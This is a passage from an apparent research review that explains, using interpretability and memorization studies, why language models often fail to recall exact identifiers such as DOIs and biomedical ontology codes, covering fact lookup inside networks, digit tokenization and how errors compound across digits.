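The researchers first replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's thoughts with the phrase "Let me think", repeated until it was as long as the original text. Accuracy on SimpleQA Verified rose from 20.6% without thinking to 26.2%. A single "Let me think" helped less, so the extra computation must have contributed to the gain. Performance on this test got worse beyond about 2,000 tokens of filler.

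The content of the thoughts also mattered. Gekhman and colleagues extracted the facts that the model had mentioned while thinking, removed any that gave away the answer, and gave the rest to the same model with thinking turned off. These facts helped more than filler of similar length. With thinking off, the model gave the wrong name for the tenth king of Nepal, but it answered correctly when given a list of the first nine.

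Thinking can also lead a model to a wrong answer. On SimpleQA Verified, the final answer was right 41.4% of the time when all the facts in the model's thoughts were true, and 26.4% of the time when at least one was false. Some of this gap exists because hard questions produce more errors in both the thoughts and the final answers, but a smaller gap remained when the researchers compared attempts at the same question.

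Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, found that reasoning models don't do their best thinking by default when they need to recall a fact, and that reinforcement learning can improve this thinking.

The extra computation might help with codes as it does with other facts. In one of Gekhman and colleagues' examples, filler alone changed a wrong year, 2019, to the right one, 2018. Recalling related facts seems less promising, because the codes of related HPO terms don't lead to the code for tremor, whereas the kings of Nepal form a sequence. A model might do better to write out the whole database record or reference, since that would recreate the setting in which it first saw the code. This is a guess based on the encoding tests, where the original passage brought out the fact.

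Thinking can't recover a code that training never stored. Across 30 pairs of models with and without thinking, Li found that thinking raised scores by only 2.3 points on average and didn't help on the most obscure questions. Those were questions that Gemini 3.1 Pro had failed, so the low scores on them partly reflect how the group was defined. Some models also declined to answer more often when thinking, which lowered their scores.

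### Which account fits identifiers

Calderon and colleagues don't report how well models encoded or recalled different types of answer. They labelled each answer by type, such as person, date, number or identifier, but used the labels mainly to balance the set and to check that reverse questions were harder across types. Their grading of numbers was also too lenient for codes, since graders were to accept 115k or 124k if the true figure was 120k.

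The facts were also much more prominent than most codes. The researchers chose Wikipedia because models were likely to have encoded its contents. Even the least visited pages in their sample are on a site that developers tend to prioritize in training data. A model may have seen a rare HPO code in a single database record, or not at all.

GPT-4o's score of 8.8% on HPO codes is hard to explain by failed recall alone. If it had encoded 95% of the codes, it would have recalled fewer than one in ten of those it had stored. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro directly recalled 65% and 74% of the Wikipedia facts they had encoded, even though they also had to pass the reverse questions. Codes may be harder to recall than names, but the difference would have to be enormous to explain GPT-4o's score, so it more likely never stored most of the codes.

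However, models do sometimes fail to recall codes they have stored. The Llama 2 model that Wang and colleagues trained on the entire HPO clearly had the codes in its parameters, yet changing one letter of a term was usually enough to make it fail. One would also expect this from the fixed biographies, since the model had learned each code from one form of the name.

GPT-4's wrong GO codes are harder to classify. An identifier's string and its link to a name are separate things to learn, and a wrong answer isn't enough to tell which one is missing. Most of the wrong codes were real codes that the model had probably memorized, but it may never have stored which terms they belonged to, or it may have stored the links and failed to use them.

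Storage is probably the main problem for the rarest codes, with recall becoming more important as codes get more common. A model has probably stored the DOI of a famous paper and may need only the right prompt to produce it. No prompt is likely to help with an HPO code that appears in one database record.

### An experiment that could decide

Calderon and colleagues' method would work on codes with a few changes. Researchers would do best to start with an open model whose training data is published, so they could count how often each name and code appear together and find the exact passages. They would give the model one of those passages, cut off just before the code, and see whether it completes it. They would then ask for the code in ordinary questions, with and without thinking, and ask the model to pick it from a list that also contains the codes of three related terms.

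| | Completes the passage | Picks the code from four | Answers the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link not stored | No | About 25% of the time | No |
| Stored but not recalled | Yes | More than 25% of the time | No |
| Stored and recalled | Yes | More than 25% of the time | Yes |

Codes are better than Wikipedia facts for testing storage. A model might guess a bassist's name from a passage about a band, but not seven arbitrary digits, so a correct completion would be strong evidence that the model had stored the code. The passage mustn't list codes in numerical order, though, because the model could then count up from the previous one.

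With an open model, researchers could also compare the probability of the true code with the probabilities of related terms' codes. If the true code is consistently more likely, even when the model writes something else, training has left some trace of the link between the term and its code. This comparison could detect the faint facts that Smith and colleagues describe.

These tests would show where recall of a code fails, but not whether exactness itself makes storage or recall harder. To test that, researchers would have to train a model from scratch on invented items, each with a code and a general description. They could show both equally often, vary the number of repetitions from one to 1,000, and separately vary the number of wordings around them. If the model still recalled the descriptions much better than codes with the same number of repetitions and wordings, rarity and repetitive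 wording couldn't be the whole explanation.

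## How a fact is looked up inside the network

Researchers can also trace a fact from layer to layer inside a network while it answers. Since 2022 they have done this for simple facts, such as which city the Space Needle is in. No published study appears to have traced a DOI or a database code in the same way, so applying these results to codes takes some inference.

### Where the fact first appears

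*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) studied GPT-2 XL, a 2019 OpenAI model with 1.5 billion parameters and 48 layers. Given the text "The Space Needle is in downtown", the model predicts "Seattle". The researchers first ran the model normally and saved the vector at every token and layer. In a second run, they added random noise to the input vectors for "Space Needle", which usually made the answer wrong. In a third run, they kept the noise but put back one saved vector to see how much of the probability of "Seattle" it restored. Researchers call this activation patching.

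Averaged over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points. Putting back a single vector, at the last token of the name in layer 15, restored 8.7 of those points. Putting back the feed-forward output at that token restored up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for the attention output.

The vector at "Needle" therefore carries the city long before the last layer. Attention can't draw on later tokens, so this vector can't contain anything about the question that follows the name. The model has to load the city along with other facts that might be needed, such as the tower's height.

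Meng and colleagues treat part of a feed-forward layer as a lookup table in the form of a matrix. If *k* is a vector for a name and *v* is a vector holding facts about it, training has set the matrix *W* so that, for many names at once,

*W × k ≈ v*

They tested this by altering *W* in one layer so that the Space Needle's *k* produced a *v* that led to "Paris". On a benchmark of 10,000 facts, such edits made the model give the new answer 99.8% of the time. One layer can evidently hold a fact, although this doesn't show that training stored the original fact in that layer.

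The "≈" may matter for codes. If stored facts interfere with each other, as Smith and colleagues suggest, *v* may come out slightly wrong. It will still nearly always lead to an American city, and often to Seattle, but it is less likely to lead to the right code if thousands of similar codes lie close by. Meng and colleagues did not test codes, so this explanation is a guess.

### From the name to the answer

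*Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) traced the remaining steps of the lookup in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. In one example, the model should complete "Beats Music is owned by" with "Apple".

The token "Music" doesn't identify the company on its own, so early attention layers bring information from "Beats" to "Music", according to the summary of earlier work in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg, 2026). Feed-forward layers then add facts about the company to the vector at "Music". That vector may also carry a known-entity feature, a signal that the model recognises the name.

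To see which facts the layers add, Geva and colleagues took the vector at the end of a name, applied the matrix that normally converts the last layer's vector into word probabilities, and looked at the 50 most probable tokens. For the quarterback Joe Montana, these included "NFL", "football" and "quarterback". For Iron Man, they included "Marvel", "armor" and "Stark", but also "3" and "2", presumably from the film titles. In the later layers, close to half of the 50 tokens also appeared in Wikipedia passages about the subject. This share fell by about 88% when the researchers switched off ten consecutive early feed-forward layers, but by less than 30% when they switched off attention instead.

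Attention then has to move the requested fact to the last token, "by". Geva and colleagues showed this with attention knockout, which blocks attention from the last token to chosen tokens in a few neighbouring layers. Blocking attention to the name in the middle and upper layers cut the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other words in earlier layers cut it by 35 to 45%. The last token therefore receives information about the requested kind of fact before it receives the fact itself from the name.

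In 68.2% of prompts, the final answer ranked first in the output of at least one attention layer. In the name's own vector, that answer ranked only about 1,000th on average, so attention has to raise it above about a thousand stronger candidates rather than simply copy a finished answer.

Geva and colleagues used only facts the models got right, so their results show how recall works when it succeeds. Recall may fail at any of these steps.

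### What newer models changed

*Too Late to Recall* (2025) found the same general layout in every language model it tested, with early layers active at the name and later ones at the last token. The type of layer that contributes most to recall varies more between models. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) found that attention layers contribute more than feed-forward layers in models based on Alibaba's Qwen.

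Hochman and colleagues showed that a fact does not sit in one particular layer. Using 2,000 facts each for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, they measured how many layers must process a name's vector before the model can recall the fact. For the prompt "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", they froze Merkel's vector after a given layer, copied it into all the higher layers, and checked whether the model still answered "German". On average, the vector needed no further processing after layer 4.6 of 32 in Llama and layer 8.0 of 36 in Qwen.

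They then fed some of the earlier layers the vector for another person, such as Bill Gates, instead of Merkel's. If the model still answered "German", it didn't need those layers to process Merkel's name. The route through the remaining layers averaged 5.9 steps in Llama and 8.0 in Qwen, counting the input as a step. A third of Llama's routes and over three quarters of Qwen's skipped at least one layer.

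About 80% of the facts in both models also had a second, longer route through deeper layers. It is unclear whether the models use these backups when researchers aren't interfering with them. Hase and colleagues found in 2023 that the best layers to edit are often not the ones that patching identifies. Routes with several steps could explain why. Hochman and colleagues suggest that an edit can work at any step the route depends on, wherever the fact is stored.

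If retrieval takes several steps, small errors could build up, and they would damage a code more than a general fact. Hochman and colleagues' results offer only weak evidence that more precise facts take more layers to recall. Recalling a continent sometimes took fewer layers than recalling a company's headquarters, but the order of difficulty differed between the two models.

Transformers are capable of exact lookup in principle. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) constructs one in which each subject's vector holds a stack of answers, one for each kind of question, and attention selects the right one. The vector needs a length of

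*6 × kinds of question × log(number of subjects) + 1*

The length grows with the logarithm of the number of subjects, so going from a thousand subjects to a million only doubles it. This proves what a network could do, but trained models may work quite differently.

### Adding up weak signals

Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up the Facts*, looked more closely at the last step, mainly in the open model Pythia-2.8B. An attention layer consists of many heads that work in parallel, each with its own parameters. Every head and every feed-forward layer adds its output to the residual stream, so each word's final score is roughly the sum of their contributions. Chughtai and colleagues used a method called direct logit attribution to calculate how much each head and feed-forward layer raised or lowered each word's score.

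For the prompt "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of", some attention heads focus on the name and raise the scores of words connected with the Colosseum, such as "Rome" and "Italy". Others focus on "in the country of" and raise the scores of many country names. Mixed heads do both, and the feed-forward layers at the last token also raise the scores of many countries without favouring the right one. "Italy" gets the highest score because both the subject and the question raise it.

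Each signal is imprecise on its own. In prompts about capitals, the heads that read the question made much the same cities more likely whichever country the prompt named. The heads that read the subject often make irrelevant answers more likely, such as "basketball" after "Michael Jordan is from the country of". Chughtai and colleagues tested only a small set of facts, which they wrote by hand. Their preliminary results suggest that the question heads depend more on the subject in larger models.

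Other studies find that models handle the subject and the question partly separately. *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that researchers can isolate the signal for the question at the last token and transplant it into another prompt. In *Promote, Suppress, Iterate*, Yan and Jia (2025) studied questions with several right answers, such as the cities of a country. The models first promoted all the answers and then suppressed the ones they had already written. This works well for a list, where every member of the group is right, but each item has only one right code.

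The additive account may also partly explain the reversal curse. Feed-forward layers load facts at the name, and attention heads read them from there. Chughtai and colleagues argue that training on "A is B" strengthens this route from A to B but not one from B to A. To name the term for HP:0001337, a model would need a separate lookup that starts from the code.

### When a shared fact beats a code

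Suppose a model has learned that tremor is a movement disorder but has only a weak link between tremor and its HPO code. The scores below are made up. The model converts each total score to a probability proportional to *e* raised to that total.

| Question and candidate answer | Signal from the question | Signal from "movement disorder" | Signal from "tremor" itself | Total | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
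| Body system: nervous | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 88% |
| Body system: urinary | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 12% |
| HPO code: tremor's | 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 35% |
| HPO code: ataxia's | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 57% |
| HPO code: a kidney disorder's | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 8% |

The model can answer the first question if it knows that tremor is a movement disorder. Texts about ataxia and other movement disorders strengthen the link between movement disorders and the nervous system, so the model can answer correctly even if it has read little about tremor.

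The same knowledge raises the scores of the codes for all movement disorders equally. Only the signal from "tremor" itself can distinguish them, and here it is too weak. The question raises the score of the code for ataxia more because, in this example, that code is more common in the training data. If the signal from "tremor" were 1.5 instead of 0.5, the right code would be the most likely, with a probability of 59%.

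GPT-4's wrong GO codes fit this pattern, since they often belonged to related concepts. But Chughtai and colleagues studied facts such as sports, countries and capitals, so applying their findings to codes is an inference. The table also treats a code as a single answer, while a model writes it in pieces.

An answer that belongs to only one item can still be easy to recall. Berlin is the capital of only one country, and models rarely get it wrong. Texts about Germany often mention Berlin, even when they have nothing to do with capitals, so the signal from "Germany" itself is strong. By contrast, the code HP:0001337 appears next to "tremor" almost only in database records and a few papers.

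### Years on a scale

Years lie on a scale, and models seem to represent some of that scale internally. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) ran names through Meta's Llama 2 models and saved the vector at the last token of each. They then fitted a linear probe on some names and tested it on others. The probe multiplies each number in the vector by a fixed weight and adds up the results. The table shows R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the average.

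| What the probe had to predict | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Location of places worldwide | 0.881 | 0.911 |
| Location of places in the US | 0.799 | 0.864 |
| Location of places in New York City | 0.219 | 0.359 |
| Year of death of historical figures | 0.785 | 0.835 |
| Release date of songs, films and books | 0.788 | 0.885 |
| Publication date of news headlines | 0.564 | 0.746 |

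Gurnee and Tegmark had expected the poor result for New York, because most of the places are obscure.

The R² of 0.835 for years of death is less impressive than it looks. The deaths range from 1000 BC to AD 2000, and *World Properties without World Models* (2026) calculated that just dividing the same people into three eras (before 500, 500 to 1400, and after 1400) gives an R² of 0.80. Dividing them by century gives 0.996. If deaths fall evenly within each century, the years have a standard deviation of about 460 years, so an R² of 0.835 means a typical error of nearly 190 years. A few very bad predictions for ancient figures could account for much of that error.

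The probe seems to pick up more than a label for each century, because its error barely rose on whole centuries that Gurnee and Tegmark left out when fitting it. But *Concept Incongruence* (2025) found no reliable representation of the year of death in a Llama model, using probes that classified whether someone was dead by a given year.

In *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, Heinzerling and Inui (2024) tested whether such a scale affects the answer. They found directions in Llama 2 13B's vectors that predicted the birth year the model would give for popular people, with an R² of 0.91. They then shifted the vector for the philosopher Karl Popper along the strongest direction. As they increased the shift, the model's answer changed from the correct 1902 to 1929, 1932 and then 1941, with no years in between. Shifting the vector the other way gave mostly 19th-century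 years but also 1619.

The same method changed the model's answer for the population of the German town of Zittau from 40,000 to 1.3 billion and then 7.5 billion. Heinzerling and Inui suggest that these jumps may reflect how the model splits numbers into tokens and how often certain numbers appear in text. The two larger figures were once the populations of China and the world. Pushing along the scale makes the answer larger or smaller, but it doesn't precisely control the digits. It also affects other facts, since changing the birth year tended to change the year of death too.

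### Which digits a rough year settles

Suppose the signal for a birth year only narrows it to within ten years of the true year, and all 21 years in that range are equally likely. The table shows what this determines about the birth years of Popper and Kuno Fischer, the philosopher born in 1824.

| Digit | Popper: 1892 to 1912 | Fischer: 1814 to 1834 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 1 |
| Second | 8 (38%) or 9 (62%) | 8 |
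| Third | 9 (38%), 0 (48%) or 1 (14%) | 1 (29%), 2 (48%) or 3 (24%) |
| Fourth | any | any |

The signal identifies the century of Fischer's birth and makes the correct decade the most likely one. It doesn't identify the century of Popper's birth, because the range crosses 1900. It can't determine the last digit of either year, and a model that picks one of the 21 years at random will be right less than 5% of the time. Any of the 21 would be close enough for someone who only wants to know roughly when the philosopher was born.

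General knowledge usually doesn't determine even the first digits of an arbitrary code, and an estimate would have to be extremely precise to be useful. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026) cites evidence that models represent whole numbers on a logarithmic scale, where the same imprecision means a larger error for a larger number. If a model could estimate the last seven digits of the *Frontiers in Digital Health* DOI, 1783907, only to within 1%, about 35,700 candidates would remain.

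### Digits on a circle

If models only had a rough sense of size, they couldn't copy or add numbers as well as they do. Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, found a more exact representation in Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. They gave the models numbers up to 2,000 and trained probes to place each digit *t* on a circle:

*t → (cos(2πt/10), sin(2πt/10))*

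The ten digits sit 36 degrees apart on a circle, and the ones, tens and hundreds each have their own circle. The probes recovered every digit of a number about 91% of the time for Llama and 92% for Mistral. When Levy and Geva instead used one circle with 2,000 positions for the whole number, the probes were right less than 1% of the time.

To test whether Llama uses these circles, researchers gave it sums such as "375 + 0 =" and rotated one digit's circle halfway. Rotating the circle for the tens digit should change 375 to 325. The model gave exactly the intended number in 10 to 15% of cases, depending on the digit, compared with 0.1% for a random replacement. It came close in about half of cases. The circles therefore affect the answer, but the model probably uses other representations as well.

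Llama's arithmetic mistakes are consistent with the model representing each digit separately. When the correct sum is 833, it is more likely to write 633 or 823 than 834. In sums of four to eight numbers, about 80% of its errors affected a single digit, often not the last one. Levy and Geva suggest that representing digits separately protects against noise. A 1% error would turn 120 into 121 if the number were represented on a continuous scale, but it is too small to turn one separately represented digit into another.

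Later work supports the idea that models represent numbers exactly. *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* (2025) recovered the exact values of numbers from their tokens' input vectors with very high accuracy. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2025) found almost the same wave-like patterns across different models and layers, and also studied numbers in ordinary text.

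In these experiments, though, the number was already in the prompt. To recall a code, the model has to get the digits from the name, and representing digits well doesn't link them to the name. Even in arithmetic, a model that represents the inputs clearly may not represent the result clearly. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) fine-tuned a small Llama model on addition and could read the last digits of the two numbers from its vectors, but found hardly any trace of the last digit of their sum.

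### Answers longer than one token

Most of this research covers very short answers, which is the main problem with applying it to codes. *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (2025) criticizes earlier studies of recall for analysing only single tokens. Geva and colleagues, for example, counted "Wash" as the answer when the full answer was "Washington", and Hochman and colleagues kept only facts with one-token answers. Their prompts also asked about one subject at a time, so the models didn't have to keep track of which number belonged to which item.

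*How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) tracked answers several tokens long through the network's layers. The first token needed the most layers to become the top candidate, and later tokens needed fewer. This makes sense for names, because "Wash" makes "ington" much more likely. The rest of an arbitrary code is hard to predict from its first digits, so each group of digits may need as many layers as the first. The study tested ordinary facts, so this point about codes is also an inference.

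A model might also produce a DOI by reciting a whole reference it has memorized. Haviv and colleagues (2023), cited by Geva and colleagues, found that early feed-forward layers are also crucial for memorized text. *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024) found that models partly rebuild a memorized passage as they generate it. Some tokens depended on the opening words that triggered the passage, while others followed from nearby words, as a closing bracket follows an opening one. In passages without a clear structure, the tokens depended on more of the opening, especially its rarer words.

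A DOI has both kinds of token. A model could predict the beginning from the journal's other DOIs, but it would have to get the last digits from the memorized reference.

Models can also memorize strings that have no pattern. *Understanding Memorisation in LLMs* (2024) trained models on random strings, which it compares to phone numbers and private keys. The models forgot old strings as they learned new ones, but the more strings they saw, the faster they learned and the less they forgot. *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (2026) likewise found that models trained on random binary sequences need fewer repetitions to memorize the next one. Neither paper traces which layers retrieve the strings.

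*Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* (2026) distinguishes three ways a model may produce a memorized phone number. It may continue the text that immediately preceded the number in training, recall the number from its owner's name, or write the number in reply to a general request for phone numbers. The lookup process that Geva and colleagues mapped starts from a name, as does a request for a particular paper's DOI. It is unclear how much of that process a model uses when it recites a memorized reference instead.

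## Tokens and digits: writing the code piece by piece

A model writes a DOI one token at a time, whether it looks up the code from the paper's title or recites a whole reference. A program called a tokenizer cuts text into these tokens, using a fixed vocabulary. Most developers build the vocabulary by starting with single characters and repeatedly merging the pair that occurs most often in a sample of text, so common words become one token and rare words become several. This method works less well for numbers, so many developers add a special rule for digits.

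### How tokenizers split numbers

GPT-2 had a single token for 1000. GPT-4 split it into 100 and 0, and early Llama models split it into four separate digits, as *Getting the most out of your tokenizer for pre-training and domain adaptation* (2024) shows. Like GPT-2, GPT-3 had no special rule for numbers. It had single tokens for some three-digit numbers but not others, and Singh and Strouse (2024), in *Tokenization counts*, found no clear pattern. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had a token for every number of up to three digits and split longer numbers into groups of three digits, starting from the left.

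Both rules are still in use. *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026) reports that Qwen uses one token per digit, while newer Llama models and OpenAI's open models use tokens of up to three digits. *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026) found that Google's Gemma also splits numbers into single digits. OpenAI's o200k_base tokenizer groups digits in threes, according to *BrahmicTokenizer-131K* (2026).

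Claude models also seem to group digits in threes from the left. *Watermark Claims Under Test* (2026) reports Anthropic's token counts for two of these models, recorded in September 2026 as a number grew one digit at a time to 40 digits. The count rose at the first, fourth and seventh digits and at every third digit after that, as it would with this grouping.

The table shows how these rules split the end of the *Frontiers in Digital Health* DOI, the HPO code for tremor, and the date 27 October 1606 written as 10271606.

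| | One token per digit | Threes from the left | Threes from the right |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of the DOI | 1 / 7 / 8 / 3 / 9 / 0 / 7 | 178 / 390 / 7 | 1 / 783 / 907 |
| Tremor | 0 / 0 / 0 / 1 / 3 / 3 / 7 | 000 / 133 / 7 | 0 / 001 / 337 |
| Date | 1 / 0 / 2 / 7 / 1 / 6 / 0 / 6 | 102 / 716 / 06 | 10 / 271 / 606 |

The splits between tokens often don't match what the digits mean. Splitting the date from the left puts the month and one digit of the day in the same token. Punctuation separates the numbers in the rest of the DOI, but the year 2026 is still split into 202 and 6.

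None of these models splits numbers from the right by default, but users can make them do so by adding commas. Singh and Strouse tested this with sums such as 8302080 + 3529456 = 11831536. Without commas, GPT-3.5 got 75.6% of the sums right and GPT-4 got 84.4%. With commas, they got 97.8% and 98.9%. Other separators, such as #, worked about as well, so the improvement didn't come just from the models being more used to numbers with commas.

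*IGC* (2025) explains that in Llama 3.1, a digit's place value within a token depends on how long the number is, so the tokens of numbers with different lengths don't line up. The token 118 stands for 118 thousand at the start of a six-digit number but 11.8 million at the start of an eight-digit one. When numbers were written without commas and the answer had more digits than either number being added, GPT-3.5 got only 8.25% of the sums right. In nearly all the sums it got wrong, the first three digits were correct but the fourth, which starts the second token, was not.

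This probably matters little for recalling codes. HPO codes all have seven digits, so the tokenizer always cuts them in the same places, and the model doesn't have to line them up with anything. A bigger problem may be that people write the same code in different ways. The digits in GO:0060219 are split into 006 / 021 / 9, but a database that drops the leading zeros would list the code as 60219, which is split into 602 / 19. The two versions have no token in common, so seeing one may not help a model much in learning the other.

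### Why the format is right when the digits are wrong

Suppose a model trains once on each of 1,000 recent DOIs from *Frontiers in Digital Health*, all ending in a seven-digit number. It sees the opening "10.3389/fdgth." and the seven-digit length 1,000 times, but each final number only once. Each example makes the opening more likely, but it also makes every final number except its own less likely.

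The model can therefore learn the format long before it learns any particular code. A model that knew the first 19 of the sample DOI's 26 characters and guessed the last seven digits would average 19.7 correct characters, or 76%, but get the whole DOI right only once in ten million tries.

In published surveys of AI research, *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* found 12 wrong DOIs that began with 10.1145, the prefix of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), for papers that the ACM did not publish. That prefix is very common in the field. The paper attributes these DOIs to language models, but it also warns that most of the references that failed its checks were real ones garbled by PDF extraction.

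A model may not learn a rule even if every code follows it. Each code in SNOMED CT, a vocabulary for health records, ends with a check digit, which software calculates from the other digits to catch typing mistakes. *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (2026) tested GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. When the models had no database to search, 18% to 54% of the codes they produced were invalid. In most settings, the check digit was wrong in more than 99% of the hallucinated codes.

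A prefix is the same each time, but the model would have to calculate a check digit from all the other digits. Even so, a 99% failure rate is surprisingly high, because randomly chosen check digits would be wrong only 90% of the time. The models may have been writing real codes with one digit changed, which would explain the higher rate because SNOMED's check digit detects every error of that kind. This is a guess, but it would mean that many of the invented codes were imperfect memories of real ones.

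### Committing to the first digits

Once a model has written a digit, that digit becomes part of the text it uses to predict the next one. The model can't go back and delete it. It could write a correction afterwards, or try out the code in its thinking before it answers, but only if something leads it to treat the first attempt as possibly wrong.

Three HPO codes show how this can go wrong. Pericharla and colleagues list HP:0001337 for tremor, HP:0001251 for ataxia and HP:0001250 for seizure. Suppose a user asks for tremor's code, and the model gives the three codes these made-up probabilities:

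| Code | Tokens | Probability of the whole code |
|---|---|---|
| Tremor | 000 / 133 / 7 | 40% |
| Ataxia | 000 / 125 / 1 | 30% |
| Seizure | 000 / 125 / 0 | 30% |

Tremor's code is the most likely of the three, with a probability of 40%, and it continues with the token 133. But the other two codes both continue with 125, which gives that token a probability of 60%. A model that always picks the most likely token writes 125 and can then only finish with the code for ataxia or seizure. Either would be a real code for the wrong term, like most of GPT-4's wrong GO answers.

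A model that sampled its tokens would write tremor's code 40% of the time. This may partly explain why models sometimes produce a code when sampling that they don't give as their first choice. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) counted a GO code as latent knowledge if the model ever produced it at a high temperature. During fine-tuning on other GO terms, the model began to give the right code for 5.8% of the terms it had previously got wrong, and it was more likely to do so if the code was latent knowledge. The result shows that some stored codes are not the model's first choice, but it doesn't show that an early token is the reason.

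A model has more room for error when it states a general fact than when it writes a code. If it begins "Tremor is a kind of", it can finish with "shaking", "involuntary movement" or "movement disorder". Even if it picks a slightly odd word, the rest of the sentence can still make the answer correct. But once it writes a wrong digit in a code, nothing it adds afterward can make that code correct.

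It would help if the model had the whole code ready before writing the first digit. In *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision*, Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026) trained small transformers to add three-digit numbers. Some models wrote the answer as three separate digits and others as a single token. To test whether the models had the whole answer ready, the researchers used probes to try to read its digits from the models' vectors just before the models began to write.

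The probes could find all three digits in the models that wrote the answer as a single token, but in the models that wrote one digit at a time, they could find only the first digit and did little better than chance on the other two. These models wrote their answers backwards, starting with the ones digit, so they didn't need the later digits to get the first one right. When they wrote in the normal order, where a carry can change the first digit, the probes could partly read the later digits. In models that both read and wrote single digits, the probes' accuracy on the second digit rose from 11% to 29%.

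So a model may write the start of a number before it has worked out the rest. A stored code could be different, because a model might retrieve it all at once instead of calculating it digit by digit. Baeumel and colleagues tested only addition, in models with just four layers.

### How errors add up

If a model has the same chance *p* of getting each digit right, and the digits are independent of each other, its chance of getting a seven-digit code right is

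*p × p × p × p × p × p × p = p⁷*

At 95% accuracy per digit, this comes to 70%, and at 80% it comes to 21%. A model could therefore get most digits right and still get most codes wrong.

Writing three digits per token doesn't avoid this, because the model makes fewer choices but each is harder. As Baeumel and colleagues point out, a random guess at three digits has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right, whether it takes three choices from ten digits or one choice from 1,000 tokens.

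The digits of a real code aren't independent, however. The probability of a whole code is

*P(first digit) × P(second digit, given the first) × … × P(seventh digit, given the first six)*

For a code the model has memorized, the later terms can be close to 1. Suppose the model has memorized 1,000 codes spread evenly over the ten million possible seven-digit numbers. Once it has written the first four digits of one, on average only 0.1 of the other memorized codes will start the same way, so the last three digits are nearly certain. If it had memorized all 43,303 GO codes, it would have to write six digits before so few others matched, and perhaps more in practice because real codes cluster in certain ranges.

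| Chance of getting each digit right, given the earlier ones | Chance of getting the whole code right |
|---|---|
| 95% for all seven | 70% |
| 80% for all seven | 21% |
| 80% for the first four, 99% for the last three | 40% |

The simple formula is even further off if the model knows some codes perfectly and others not at all. Suppose it knows 80% of the codes and picks random digits for the rest. It gets 82% of all digits right and 80% of all codes right, but the formula, given 82%, would predict only 25% of codes right. Researchers therefore can't work out a model's accuracy on codes from its average accuracy on digits.

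The last digits are sometimes the hardest to get right. GPT-4's errors on American billing codes, for example, mostly came after the third character. The end of a code is easy only if the model has memorized the code, and it is the hardest part if the model has worked out the beginning from a pattern or general knowledge.

### A preference for small digits

When a model has no idea which digit comes next, it may fall back on the digits that are most common in its training text. Small digits are more common at the start of numbers in many kinds of data, from populations to financial records. Benford's law gives the share of numbers that start with the digit *d* as

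*P(d) = log₁₀(1 + 1/d)*

About 30% of numbers start with 1 and fewer than 5% with 9. *Benford's Curse* (Shao, Lu and Yang, 2025) found that digits in the training data for OLMo 2, an open model, follow this pattern closely.

To test whether models pick up the same preference, they collected seven kinds of problems: addition and subtraction, multiplication, division, evaluating a function, finding a root to the nearest whole number, solving a simple equation, and continuing a sequence. They chose the problems so that each digit from 0 to 9 made up 10% of the digits in the correct answers. All the open models they tested wrote too many small digits. The digit 1 often made up more than 12% of the digits Mistral-7B wrote.

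They also looked at the first wrong digit in each of Mistral-7B's wrong answers. Small digits were even more common there, and the distribution was close to Benford's law. They did not run this analysis on OLMo or Llama 3.1, whose tokens can contain several digits.

Shao and colleagues traced this bias to the feed-forward layers near the end of the network. When a model gave several digits about the same probability in a middle layer, the probability of 1 then rose faster than that of larger digits. Each feed-forward layer contains thousands of units called neurons, which make certain tokens more or less likely. Across the whole model, the neurons' combined bias toward each digit closely matched how common that digit is in OLMo's training data, with a correlation of 0.949.

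Finally, they switched off the 0.01% of neurons that most strongly favoured the digit 1, but only while the model was writing digits. The models wrote fewer 1s, but their accuracy hardly changed. The table shows some of the results.

| Model and task | Share of digits that were 1, before → after | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, nearest whole root | 21.6% → 10.7% | −0.08 |
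| Mistral-7B, next in sequence | 11.9% → 10.7% | −1.42 |
| Llama 2 7B, evaluating a function | 16.3% → 11.2% | +0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, simple equations | 15.9% → 14.1% | +0.68 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, next in sequence | 14.1% → 12.4% | +1.34 |

Shao and colleagues argue that digit bias causes some errors because this intervention corrected some answers. On simple equations, Qwen2.5-7B went from wrong to right on 5.05% of the problems. But its overall accuracy rose by only 0.68 points, so it must also have gone from right to wrong on about 4.4%. Almost any disturbance to the model might correct some answers and spoil others. The experiment shows that these neurons affect how often the model writes 1, but gives only weak evidence that they cause many of its mistakes.

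The link to training data is also only a correlation, as Shao and colleagues acknowledge. They counted the digits in OLMo's training data, but the models in the table were trained on other data.

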